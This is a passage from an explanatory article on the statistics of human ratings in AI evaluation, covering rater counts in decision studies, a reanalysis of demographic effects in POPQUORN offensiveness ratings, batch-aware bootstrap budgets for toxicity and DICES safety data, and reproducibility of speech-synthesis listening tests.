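Decision studies sometimes show that adding prompts improves a measurement more than adding raters does. In Brennan's example, this is because the variance from prompts that suit some writers better than others is almost four times the corresponding variance for raters.

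Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that their benchmark would need 27 raters to reach G = 0.8 with the present 290 sentences. This number depends on σ²_s, the true variance between systems. The variance of the eight published averages, computed with a divisor of eight, is 0.0119. Using this as σ²_s reproduces both the coefficient of 0.336 and the 27 raters, so the calculation seems to treat the observed variance of the averages as true variance between systems.

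But the observed averages contain error, which spreads them out. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, shows the same problem with estimates of model ability. Subtracting the error variance from the observed variance corrects for this. For the emoji systems, the observed variance is 0.0136 (dividing by seven, as an unbiased estimate requires), and the three error terms add up to 0.0236. The unbiased estimate of σ²_s is therefore about −0.010, and Brennan's formula for mean squares gives the same value.

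A true variance cannot be negative, but an estimate can be because of sampling error. Analysts often set negative estimates to zero before a decision study, according to *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education. Doing so here makes G zero for any number of raters. If three people who disagree this much judged eight equally good systems, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 0.43 points on average, which is more than the gap observed here.

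So 27 is the answer to a hypothetical question, and other assumptions about the true variance give very different answers:

| Assumed true variance between systems | Raters needed for G = 0.8 with 290 sentences |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 8 |
| 0.0119 (the observed spread) | 27 |
| 0.006 | about 60 |
| 0.003 | about 160 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

The data are consistent with every value of σ²_s in the table, since a rough 95 per cent interval from the same F ratio runs from 0 to about 0.04. The conclusion that adding sentences cannot make up for having too few raters is much safer, because it holds for any plausible value of σ²_s. Even if the true variance were 0.04, G could not exceed about 0.64 with three raters, however many sentences they rated.

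The rater-by-system variance is uncertain too, as Sadab and Sakhawat acknowledge, because it is estimated from only three people. For example, Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated scores from three language-model judges and estimates the variance in severity between them at 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Sadab and Sakhawat sensibly recommend a small pilot and a decision study before any large collection of ratings, but the pilot needs more than three raters, even if each judges only a few dozen items.

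### Should raters count as fixed or random?

The case against the leaderboard depends on treating the three raters as a random factor. If they are fixed instead, the variance shares imply a generalizability coefficient of about 0.92, so the ranking would be highly reproducible with new sentences as long as the same three people judged them.

Radiology researchers compare imaging methods by having several doctors read the same scans. For such studies, Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend treating readers as fixed if there are fewer than four, because three people are unlikely to represent a profession and a random-reader analysis of their results has little chance of detecting a difference. In one of their planning examples, a study with five random readers needs 213 cases for 80 per cent power, while a study with three doesn't reach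 that power even with 2,000. They argue that a result for particular readers can still be an important first step when nobody has studied the question before.

*Evaluation of deep-learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* used the fixed analysis because it had only five observers, but it also reports the random one, which gave wider confidence intervals. Under the random analysis, almost all the conclusions about ultra-low-dose scans stayed the same, but at the full dose one reconstruction method lost its significant advantage over the older method on two of the image-quality questions.

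A second argument for treating raters as fixed, whatever their number, is that sometimes they are the measuring instrument. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats language-model judges as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately and have no population of models in mind. A company whose permanent panel approves every release could treat its human raters as fixed for the same reason. Messing's error bars still include the variation between judges, so they are wider than a fixed panel strictly requires.

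The argument for treating raters as random is that people consult a leaderboard to learn which system is better, and hardly anyone wants to know what three particular volunteers preferred. Brennan makes the same point about essay prompts. In the writing example, treating prompts as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88, but the investigator can then no longer infer what would happen with other prompts. Brennan adds that if both prompts and raters were fixed, every repetition of the study would use the same ones, and the measurement would have no error by definition.

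Having few raters is a poor reason to treat them as fixed if the conclusion is meant to be general. Hillis and Schartz accept that a fixed-reader result does not extend to other readers, and they ask researchers to state which populations their conclusions cover and why. For the emoji benchmark, a fair statement would be that these three people, on average, gave Gemma higher scores than Grok, and that the study can't show whether other Bangla speakers would. Even the claim about these three people needs care, because the average combines one person who strongly rewarded length with two who mostly did not.

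### Extra raters who make the same mistakes

The figure of 27 raters also depends on each new rater's tastes being an independent draw from the population. The three raters in the emoji study were all university-educated and of similar age. If people like them share a taste that other Bangla speakers lack, recruiting 24 more from the same group would not average it out.

Adding language-model judges to a panel can add little information when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The majority opinion of 100 people on each pair served as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the design effect for nine votes on the same item is 1 + 8 × 0.391, or about 4.1, which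 makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6 independent ones.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. Choosing judges from different companies did not prevent correlated errors, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies. Kohli tested only classification and choices between two answers, so the correlation could be higher or lower when judges score open-ended writing.

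## Do rater groups differ? A reanalysis of offensiveness ratings

In the summarization and emoji studies, rater severity cancelled out because each rater judged all the systems. It does not cancel out when researchers compare groups of raters, for instance to test whether older people find a comment more offensive than younger people do. Each person belongs to only one age group, so their severity affects only that group's average. If a group has five members and one is very severe, the group will look severe however many comments its members rate.

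### The original study

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset built to measure such differences. It contains 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people on four language tasks. For the offensiveness task, Pei and Jurgens drew a sample of 262 people from the recruitment platform Prolific, matched to the US population in sex, age and race. Each person rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). This produced 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments, or about 8.7 per comment. In choosing comments, Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline ones, where they expected a rater's background to matter most.

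Pei and Jurgens then used a mixed-effects model to predict the ratings from gender, race, age and education. Each coefficient is the difference in points between one group and a reference group, with the other characteristics held constant. Black raters scored the comments 0.18 points higher than Asian raters did, while white raters scored them 0.10 lower and Hispanic raters 0.41 lower. Raters aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men and women did not differ significantly, but non-binary raters gave lower scores than men. Education made no significant difference. They concluded that Black raters find the same comments more offensive than all other racial groups do, and that people over 60 find them more offensive than middle-aged people do.

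Their model had a random intercept for each comment, which kept a group from looking more sensitive just because it happened to see nastier comments. It had no random intercept for raters, so it treated one person's 50 ratings as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group.

### Adding the raters to the model

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reproduced this model and then added a random intercept for each rater. These are some of their results, with standard errors in brackets:

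| Group | Difference, comments only | p | Difference, comments and raters | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.183 (0.045) | <0.001 | 0.187 (0.160) | 0.24 |
| Hispanic | −0.406 (0.078) | <0.001 | −0.397 (0.279) | 0.16 |
| White | −0.105 (0.038) | 0.005 | −0.099 (0.135) | 0.46 |
| Non-binary | −0.235 (0.060) | <0.001 | −0.229 (0.215) | 0.29 |
| Woman | −0.021 (0.020) | 0.30 | −0.015 (0.072) | 0.84 |
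| Aged 25–29 | −0.300 (0.045) | <0.001 | −0.297 (0.159) | 0.06 |
| Aged 30–34 | −0.279 (0.042) | <0.001 | −0.277 (0.150) | 0.07 |
| Aged 60–64 | 0.196 (0.051) | <0.001 | 0.190 (0.180) | 0.29 |

The reference groups are Asian raters, men and people over 65. The original analysis used the youngest group as the reference for age, so its age coefficients differ from these.

In the first model, 14 of the 16 demographic coefficients were significant, but none were in the second. The coefficients hardly changed. Adding rater effects shifts a model towards giving each person equal weight, and the raters already had roughly equal weight because each rated about 50 comments.

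The standard errors grew by almost the same factor, between 3.55 and 3.57. The first model leaves out the correlation ρ that severity creates between one person's ratings, so its variances are too small by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect, where m is the number of comments per rater. This factor is the same for every demographic coefficient because gender, race, age and education are constant within a rater.

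The published standard errors therefore give a rough value of ρ. For Black raters the standard error rose from 0.0447 to 0.1597, so the design effect is (0.1597/0.0447)², or about 12.8. With 50 ratings per person, ρ is about 11.8/49, or 0.24. For comparisons between groups of raters, the 13,036 ratings have an effective sample size of 13,036/12.8, or about 1,000 independent ratings. These figures are approximations derived from two standard errors, and Maurer and colleagues do not report them. They assume that each person gave the same number of ratings and that the second model's standard error is correct.

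By the same reasoning, a coefficient had to be about seven standard errors from zero in the original model to remain significant after the correction. The furthest from zero in Pei and Jurgens's table was 6.2 standard errors away, so none of the effects would have remained significant with their choice of reference groups.

### Predictors that vary only between raters

Economists know this problem from studies that combine data on individual workers with data on their industry or region. In *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables*, Moulton (1990) warned that the usual regression methods assume independent errors, an assumption that is rarely appropriate for grouped data. Econometricians now call the formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ the Moulton factor (*Cluster-Robust Inference*, 2022).

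The mistake has the opposite effect on a predictor that varies only within clusters. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) includes a simulation with 40 clusters of ten observations and an intraclass correlation of 0.77. For a predictor that was constant within each cluster, the true variance of the coefficient was 7.94 times the variance computed under independence. For a predictor that varied only within clusters, the ratio was 0.23, so the usual error bar was about twice as long as necessary. In a rating study, a rater's age is constant within that rater's cluster of ratings. If every rater judges every system, the system varies only within clusters, so the second result applies, apart from the effect of raters' preferences for particular systems. The same ratings can therefore be strong evidence about systems but weak evidence about groups of people.

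More ratings from each person barely help with a comparison between groups. Taking ρ as 0.24 and keeping the mix of raters the same, the standard error for the difference between Black and Asian raters would change as follows:

| Raters | Ratings per rater | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 50 | 13,100 | 0.160 |
| 262 | 100 | 26,200 | 0.157 |
| 262 | no limit | no limit | 0.155 |
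| 524 | 50 | 26,200 | 0.113 |
| 1,310 | 10 | 13,100 | 0.079 |

After a rater has rated 50 comments, their own severity is already fairly clear, but only adding more raters can show how severe other members of the group are. Spreading the original number of ratings over five times as many people would halve the standard error, though recruiting them would cost more.

Some of the groups in POPQUORN were very small. Only 65 of the 262 raters did not identify as white, according to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025). The standard errors allow a rough estimate of how many of these raters were in each group. The standard error of 0.072 for women comes from comparing two groups of roughly 120 people each, which implies that individual raters' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.56. With that spread, the standard errors for race correspond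 to about 35 Black raters, 20 Asian raters and five Hispanic raters. The largest racial difference in the original analysis, which had a p-value far below 0.001, therefore seems to be based on about five people.

### What the lost significance means

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between Black and Asian raters runs from about −0.13 to 0.50 on a five-point scale. The data are therefore consistent with no difference but also with a difference of half a point, so they don't show that the groups agree. If the true difference were 0.19, a study like this would detect it only about a fifth of the time. Detecting a difference that size 80 per cent of the time would take about 1,500 raters with the same mix of backgrounds.

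The age results are the closest to significance. Raters in the three groups between 25 and 39 scored the comments 0.26 to 0.30 points lower than raters over 65, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.08. These three results are not independent, because all of them use the same reference group, so a few unusually severe raters over 65 would produce all three. Comparing each age group separately with the oldest is also an inefficient way to detect a gradual trend, and a trend test might give a clearer answer.

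Maurer and colleagues' main analysis of POPQUORN estimates 455 effects, including those of many features of the comments' wording, and strongly pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero. No demographic characteristic had a clear effect on its own. However, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. Older and younger people may therefore disagree about certain comments even if their average scores are similar.

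This finding needs some caution because the model has random intercepts but no random slopes. People of the same age may differ in how strongly they react to hateful words. Without a slope for each rater, the model counts one person's habitual reaction as new evidence for every such comment, which is what caused the false positives in Barr and colleagues' simulations. Maurer and colleagues say that adding slopes would have been computationally infeasible, and the POPQUORN model already took more than four days to run. The missing slopes matter less for the demographic coefficients in the table above. A rater's age is the same for every comment, so there can be no rater slope for age. Age groups may disagree more about some comments than others, but this should largely average out over 1,500 comments.

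### Studies with and without rater effects

Maurer and colleagues compare their analysis with three earlier regression studies, none of which included random intercepts for raters. The three are Pei and Jurgens's study, Larimore and colleagues' (2021) study of ratings of racist language, and *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021). The last two also left out random intercepts for items.

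This omission makes some of their findings more doubtful than others. Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people rate 20 comments each. If ρ were 0.24 there too, the design effect would be about 5.6 and the standard errors would be about 2.4 times too small. With so many raters, moderate differences between large groups could still be statistically significant after correcting for this.

Several analyses from 2025 and 2026 include rater effects and still find differences between groups. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, studied 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. In a regression without random effects, every demographic coefficient was significant. After they added random intercepts for raters and tweets, gender and age were no longer significant. Latino raters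 were still less likely than white raters to call a tweet sexist, raters with only a high school education were less likely than those with a bachelor's degree, and raters living in Africa were much less likely than those in Europe. The rater and tweet intercepts were added at the same time, so the comparison does not show how much of the change came from the raters.

Mohammadi and colleagues also state that demographic factors account for 8 per cent of the variance in the labels, but this seems to be a misreading. Their random effects have variances of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for raters and 0.30 for languages, and a logistic model has a fixed residual variance of π²/3, or 3.29. The three random effects make up 92.3 per cent of the total, which is the figure they report, so the remaining 8 per cent is residual variance and does not measure the effect of demographics. Differences between individual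 raters account for about 13 per cent of the total.

The broadest evidence comes from *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026), which analysed eight datasets of safety and offensiveness ratings. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to a model with random effects for raters and items significantly improved the fit in six of the eight. One of the six was DIVE, in which 636 people judged AI-generated images. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), the original analysis of DIVE, had found differences between ethnic groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which has no term for individual raters. Demographic differences remained in DIVE when the later model accounted for individual raters.

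Saakyan and colleagues tested all the demographic variables together, while the POPQUORN reanalysis tests each coefficient separately. A joint test can detect a pattern spread over several groups even if no single comparison is significant, but it does not show which groups differ.

The differences between demographic groups are small compared with those between individuals. Accounting for age, gender and ethnicity reduced the unexplained variance between raters by about 5 per cent on average, so most of the variation in severity is between people who share all three. The 5 per cent figure may be too high, because extra predictors always fit some noise. The largest reduction, 10.5 per cent, was in a dataset where the improvement in fit was not statistically significant.

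Saakyan and colleagues also grouped raters into cultural zones, which are sets of countries with similar values and histories. Adding the zones to demographics improved predictions in six of the eight datasets. The largest reduction in rater variance, about 18 per cent, was in CulturalFrames, where raters from each culture judged a separate set of images. A random effect for images can't fully separate the raters' standards from the content they saw, so this result is weaker evidence than results from datasets where different groups judged the same items.

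When all groups judge the same AI systems, differences in severity between groups cancel, as they do between individual raters. The mix of raters therefore affects the ranking only if groups prefer different systems. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that groups differ in which chatbots they prefer, particularly across age groups. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Sampling error also moves ranks, especially in small groups and between chatbots of similar quality, so part of each figure would appear even if all groups had the same preferences.

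## Safety and toxicity ratings collected in batches

People scored the systems' output in the studies of summaries and emojis, but in research on toxic or unsafe content they often supply the reference answers. Raters label online comments or chatbot conversations, and researchers compare two systems by how closely each one's labels match the human labels. Raters usually label many items in a row, so one person's habits affect a whole batch of labels.

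*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulates how much this matters. It corrects an assumption about how many ratings a comparison needs, found in three earlier papers mostly by the same researchers.

### Splitting a budget between items and ratings

A budget of 1,000 ratings can cover 1,000 comments once or 100 comments ten times each. In the earlier papers, N is the number of items and K is the number of ratings per item, so the budget is N × K.

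*Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulator that started this line of work. It generates human ratings for a set of items, along with outputs from two systems. System A behaves exactly like the human raters, and system B differs from them slightly. A metric then measures how close each system comes to the human ratings. Because A is better by construction, a good test should detect a difference. With 1,000 items and five ratings each, methods that used all five ratings generally estimated the p-value more accurately than those that used only one.

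Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, varied the number of items (N) and the number of ratings per item (K). For mean absolute error, the average distance between a system's mean rating of an item and the human mean, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item gave lower p-values than spreading the same total number of ratings over more items. More items worked better for a metric that only counts how often system A comes closer to the human mean than system B does.

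In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulation to labels without a numerical order. One rating per item was usually best when they measured accuracy, meaning how often a system's most common label matches the most common human label. When they compared the full distributions of labels, the best designs often had 80 or more ratings per item. For every dataset they tried, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 ratings.

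All three papers treat the ratings of different items as independent. Homan and colleagues ignored the dependence between one person's ratings to focus on disagreement within items.

### Three datasets that identify the raters

To drop this assumption, Pandita and colleagues needed datasets that record who gave each rating. They used three:

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Items per rater | Ratings per item |
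|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 350 conversations | 123 | 350 | 123 |
| Stanford toxicity | 107,620 comments | 17,280 | 20 per batch | 5 |
| D3CODE | 4,554 comments | 4,309 | 40 | at least 24 |

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. Every rater judged every conversation on 16 safety criteria, a fully crossed design. Aroyo and colleagues then excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Pandita and colleagues describe the dataset as having 123 raters, so their simulations may include these 19. Including them would exaggerate the differences between raters.

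*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* describes the toxicity dataset, in which the same five people rated all 20 comments in a batch. The choice of five followed a pilot in which ten people rated each comment. For 78 per cent of comments, the share of raters who found the comment toxic after five ratings was within 10 per cent of the share after all ten. This is weak support for stopping at five, because the ten ratings include the first five.

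Each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings, and each questionnaire covered 20 comments, which makes about 26,900 completed questionnaires. Only 17,280 people took part, so some must have completed more than one. Different batches may therefore share a rater, and an analysis that accounts only for dependence within each batch can miss some of the dependence.

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited people in 21 countries to judge how offensive comments were. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment.

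### What each resampling scheme preserves

Pandita and colleagues use the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary between studies by drawing new datasets, with replacement, from the existing ratings. The method only works if the draws imitate how chance affected the original study. The researchers compare three ways of drawing the new datasets.

Crossed resampling draws items and raters separately. It requires a dataset like DICES, where everyone rated everything:

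1. Draw items with replacement.
2. Draw raters with replacement, once for the whole dataset.
3. Take each drawn rater's rating of each drawn item.

Within-item resampling does not keep track of raters from one item to the next:

1. Draw items with replacement.
2. For each drawn item, draw a new set of raters from the people who rated it.

Batch resampling suits the toxicity data:

1. Draw whole batches.
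2. Within each drawn batch, draw items with replacement.
3. Draw one set of raters from the people who rated that batch, and use their ratings for all the items drawn from it.

Crossed resampling has the same form as the pigeonhole bootstrap, which Art Owen described in 2007. Homan and colleagues mention Owen's method as an alternative to their own, which draws ratings within each item.

An invented table of nine toxicity ratings shows the difference:

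| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Comment B | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comment C | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Rater 3 always scores two points higher than rater 1, and comment C always gets two points more than comment A. If crossed resampling draws rater 3 twice, the scores of all the drawn comments rise together, as they would in a study that happened to recruit severe raters. Within-item resampling might draw rater 3 twice for comment A and not at all for comment B, so differences in severity largely average out. It preserves the differences between comments because it draws each comment's ratings only from that comment. Drawing the nine ratings individually preserves neither pattern.

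The raters' averages are 2, 3 and 4, which have a variance of 2/3. The comments' averages have the same variance. Crossed resampling divides both variances by three, because it draws three raters and three comments. Within-item resampling draws a rater nine separate times, so it divides the rater variance by nine. Individual resampling divides both variances by nine.

| What the bootstrap draws | Rater severity | Differences between comments | Standard error of the average |
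|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings | lost | lost | 0.38 |
| Comments, then new raters for each comment | lost | preserved | 0.54 |
| Comments and raters separately | preserved | preserved | 0.67 |

A confidence interval based on individual ratings would be little more than half as long as one based on crossed resampling.

Suppose the table is one batch of many, each with its own three raters. Batch resampling first draws batches, then draws comments and raters separately within each one. If all three raters in a batch are severe, the high scores they give are included or left out together. Within-item resampling would instead treat each of those comments as separate evidence of high toxicity.

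### How much the budgets rise

In the 2026 simulations, the outputs of systems A and B are also human ratings, which the simulator resamples for the same items as the reference ratings. It makes B worse by randomly altering 10 to 40 per cent of B's ratings. Pandita and colleagues tested eight metrics, nine budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, and up to 100 ratings per item, and ran 1,000 simulated studies for each setting.

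Their p-value is how often a score simulated without a true difference exceeds a score simulated with one. It therefore describes a typical study, and some studies of the same size would miss the difference. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to about 75 per cent power in a one-sided test.

The table gives the smallest budget that gave a p-value below 0.05. "Raters ignored" means within-item resampling, and "raters tracked" means batch resampling for the toxicity data and crossed resampling for DICES. In this study, mean absolute error compares the full distributions of labels.

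| Dataset | Share of B's ratings altered | Metric | Raters ignored | Raters tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 30% | Accuracy | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity | 30% | Mean absolute error | 500 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity | 20% | Accuracy | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity | 20% | Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| DICES | 30% | Accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES | 30% | Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
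| DICES | 20% | Accuracy | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |
| DICES | 20% | Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |

For toxicity with 30 per cent noise, respecting batches roughly triples the required budget on both metrics, according to a rough interpolation from the published p-values that again assumes normal scores. The budget rises from about 410 to 1,210 ratings for accuracy, and from about 260 to 810 for mean absolute error. Without interpolation, the increase appears fivefold for accuracy and twofold for mean absolute error, but much of this difference comes from the coarse grid of budgets, which jumps from 500 to 1,000 and then to 2,500.

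The best designs for accuracy assigned one rater to each batch of 20 comments. With clusters of that size, a design effect of three implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.1.

On DICES with 30 per cent noise, the required budgets for accuracy and mean absolute error are the same whether or not the simulation tracks raters, but the p-values differ. For accuracy at 5,000 ratings, the p-value is 0.045 with tracking and 0.019 without it, and tracking makes the error bar about a fifth longer. With 20 per cent noise, accuracy never reaches significance when the simulation tracks raters, even with 50,000 ratings. In crossed resampling, K is both the number of ratings per item and the total number of raters, and it never exceeds 100. Once K reaches 100, a larger budget can only add conversations.

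### Why these budgets are a poor guide for planning

Random noise is a crude substitute for a worse system because it affects every item at the same rate, while a real system may handle insults well and miss sarcasm. The simulation therefore leaves out most of the item-by-system variance, which favours designs with few items. On DICES, for example, mean absolute error reached significance with 100 raters and ten conversations, a sample few researchers would trust to represent everything a chatbot might say.

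The simulation may also exaggerate the effect of rater severity. It draws separate sets of raters to stand in for systems A and B, so a severe set can make the systems look different. Real systems' outputs don't come from raters, and researchers compare both systems with the same human labels.

The toxicity dataset also has only five raters per comment, so when the simulator draws 20 ratings of a comment, it repeats the opinions of those five. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that this is a poor substitute for recruiting more people. When they cut DICES down to five raters, its p-values followed much the same pattern as those for the toxicity dataset, so the low budgets found for that dataset may partly reflect its small number of raters.

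The published p-values are also the lowest across all tested values of K, so they are slightly optimistic. A researcher who had to choose K in advance might get higher p-values.

For D3CODE, the study used only within-item resampling, so it does not estimate how much tracking raters would raise the budget. Pandita and colleagues note that datasets in which raters' workloads overlap irregularly may need other resampling schemes. Few public datasets allow such work because most omit rater identifiers. An anonymous code for each rater and batch would let later analysts choose the right scheme.

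### One rating per item or many?

Pandita and colleagues recommend that creators of evaluation datasets consider collecting more ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026), two members of the group, write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that reliable results often need more than ten ratings per item. Steen and Markert found instead that one judgement per summary was the most efficient choice when evaluating summaries. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per item is best for finding the better of two classifiers when the budget is large enough.

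Most of this conflict disappears when the goals are considered separately. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise notes that the best way to divide a labelling budget depends on the goal. Dorner and Hardt assume each item has a correct yes-or-no answer, the one most people would give, and only want to know which classifier gives it more often.

Suppose each rater gives the majority answer 80 per cent of the time. The raters' errors hide part of the difference between two classifiers, so a true gap of one percentage point appears as 0.6 points on average. If three raters vote on each item, the labels are right 89.6 per cent of the time and the visible gap grows to 0.79 points, or 1.32 times as much. But for the same money, single labels would cover three times as many items, which shrinks the standard error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Single labels are therefore better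 for detecting the difference, since three votes can never increase the visible gap by more than a factor of 1.5. This conclusion can fail if labelling errors systematically favour the worse classifier, or if finding new items is expensive.

Many ratings per item are more useful when the aim is to reproduce the range of human opinion. Suppose 60 per cent of people find a comment toxic, and system A calls it toxic 60 per cent of the time and system B 70 per cent. If the study draws five human ratings and five outputs per system, the observed system and human shares differ by an average of 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B. These differences are nearly all due to chance. With 100 draws each, the averages fall to about 0.06 for A and 0.10 for B, which makes A much easier to recognise as the better system. Using more comments would also reveal the difference eventually, but it would cost more.

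The group's advice follows this division. Korn and Welty recommend more items for measuring accuracy and more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion. However, the group's results for accuracy are inconsistent. In *Forest vs Tree*, the best number of ratings per item for accuracy was one for DICES and two for D3CODE. In the 2026 study, it was 40 and 100 respectively, even when the simulation ignored raters' identities. The two studies generate ratings and noise differently, which may explain the change, but the case for using single ratings to measure accuracy is still less secure than Dorner and Hardt's theorem suggests. In their theorem, a classifier gives one fixed answer per item, while these simulations take a majority vote over several outputs.

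Neither recommendation covers how many different people should do the rating. Korn and Welty illustrate the choice with a restaurant where either 1,000 people try one meal each or 20 people all try the same 50 meals. Both plans produce 1,000 ratings, but they differ in the number of people and the number of ratings per meal. These two numbers can vary separately, as the following designs show. The standard errors are for the average rating and assume invented variances of 0.2 for rater severity, 0.3 for items and 0.5 for the residual.

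| Items | Ratings per item | Different raters | Ratings per rater | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 0.128 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 50 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.032 |

Dorner and Hardt's theorem assumes a new random draw of raters for every item, so it does not cover designs in which the same 20 people rate every item. A study with 20 ratings per item can involve far more than 20 people if different raters rate different items.

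Crossed resampling cannot separate the effect of more ratings per item from the effect of a larger panel. For mean absolute error on DICES with 30 per cent noise, the best K rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation tracked raters. Pandita and colleagues interpret this as a need for more raters per item, but the extra raters also enlarged the panel, and a larger panel with fewer ratings per item might have worked equally well.

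## Listening tests for synthetic speech: what happens within a session

In the toxicity data, one person's habits affected a whole batch of labels. Listeners who judge synthetic speech also rate many clips in a row, and their scores depend partly on the other clips in the session.

The most common format is the mean opinion score (MOS) test. *TTSDS2* (2025) describes it as listeners hearing one clip at a time and rating it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A system's MOS is the average of its ratings. A listener may rate well over a hundred clips in one sitting.

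Listeners differ widely in how harshly they rate speech. Rosenberg and Ramabhadran (2017), in *Bias and Statistical Significance in Evaluating Speech Synthesis with Mean Opinion Scores*, examined 46 earlier listening tests and found that, on average, the most generous and the harshest listener in a test differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. They warn against using any statistical test without adjusting for such differences.

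The gap between the harshest and most lenient listeners overstates the typical difference between listeners, and it grows with the number of listeners. If 20 listeners' averages follow a normal distribution, a two-point gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.54. Some of that spread is noise in each listener's average. If all of it came from differences in how harshly listeners rate, the choice of listeners alone would give a system's MOS a standard error of 0.12, however many clips each person rated.

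### Repeating the same test

Rerunning a test is a direct way to check its error bar. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) reran 113 of Google's listening tests with the same questions and clips, within about a year of the original. Some were MOS tests of a single system. The others were AB tests, in which listeners heard two systems and rated which sounded better on a scale from −3 to +3. Each test collected one rating for each of about 1,000 clips or pairs.

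If a score has standard error SE and its errors are normally distributed, two runs should differ by 2SE/√π on average, or about 1.13 standard errors. Camp and colleagues compared this prediction with the differences they observed:

| | MOS | AB |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average difference between runs | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Predicted if all ratings are independent | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Predicted by a bootstrap that draws whole listeners | 0.069 | 0.045 |

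The usual standard error for MOS was about 2.8 times too small. This implies a design effect of about 8, so 1,000 ratings carried roughly as much information as 125 independent ones. Using a bootstrap that resampled whole listeners, with all their ratings, almost removed the discrepancy. To check whether cluster size explained the larger standard errors, Camp and colleagues shuffled the ratings between listeners and repeated the bootstrap. The standard errors fell almost to their original values, so the similarity among each listener's ratings must have caused the increase.

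The comparison should have favoured the usual formula, because both runs used the same clips and some listeners may have taken part twice. A lucky choice of sentences, for example, would have raised both scores. The evidence is weaker for individual tests. MOS tests with larger clustered standard errors tended to change more between runs (a rank correlation of 0.38), while the usual standard errors barely predicted the changes. Among AB tests, the clustered standard errors predicted the changes no better than the usual ones.

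Dependence was less of a problem in AB tests. AB scores had a correlation of 0.98 between runs, compared with 0.84 for the difference between two systems' MOS. Camp and colleagues suggest that people agree more when they compare two clips directly. Another likely reason is that a listener's severity applies to both clips in an AB test, so it cancels. It does not cancel between two separate MOS tests, which may use different listeners. Camp and colleagues recommend AB tests for comparing systems.

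In *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023) recommend giving each listener fewer clips, which they found can make results more reproducible at no extra cost. The design effect formula predicts this benefit. They also found that individual listeners' behaviour changes over time, which adds variation that a test's standard confidence interval leaves out.

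### Errors that all listeners share

Camp and colleagues used the same setup in both runs, so any error caused by the setup affected both equally. One such error is range-equalizing bias, listeners' tendency to use the whole scale regardless of the range of quality they hear.

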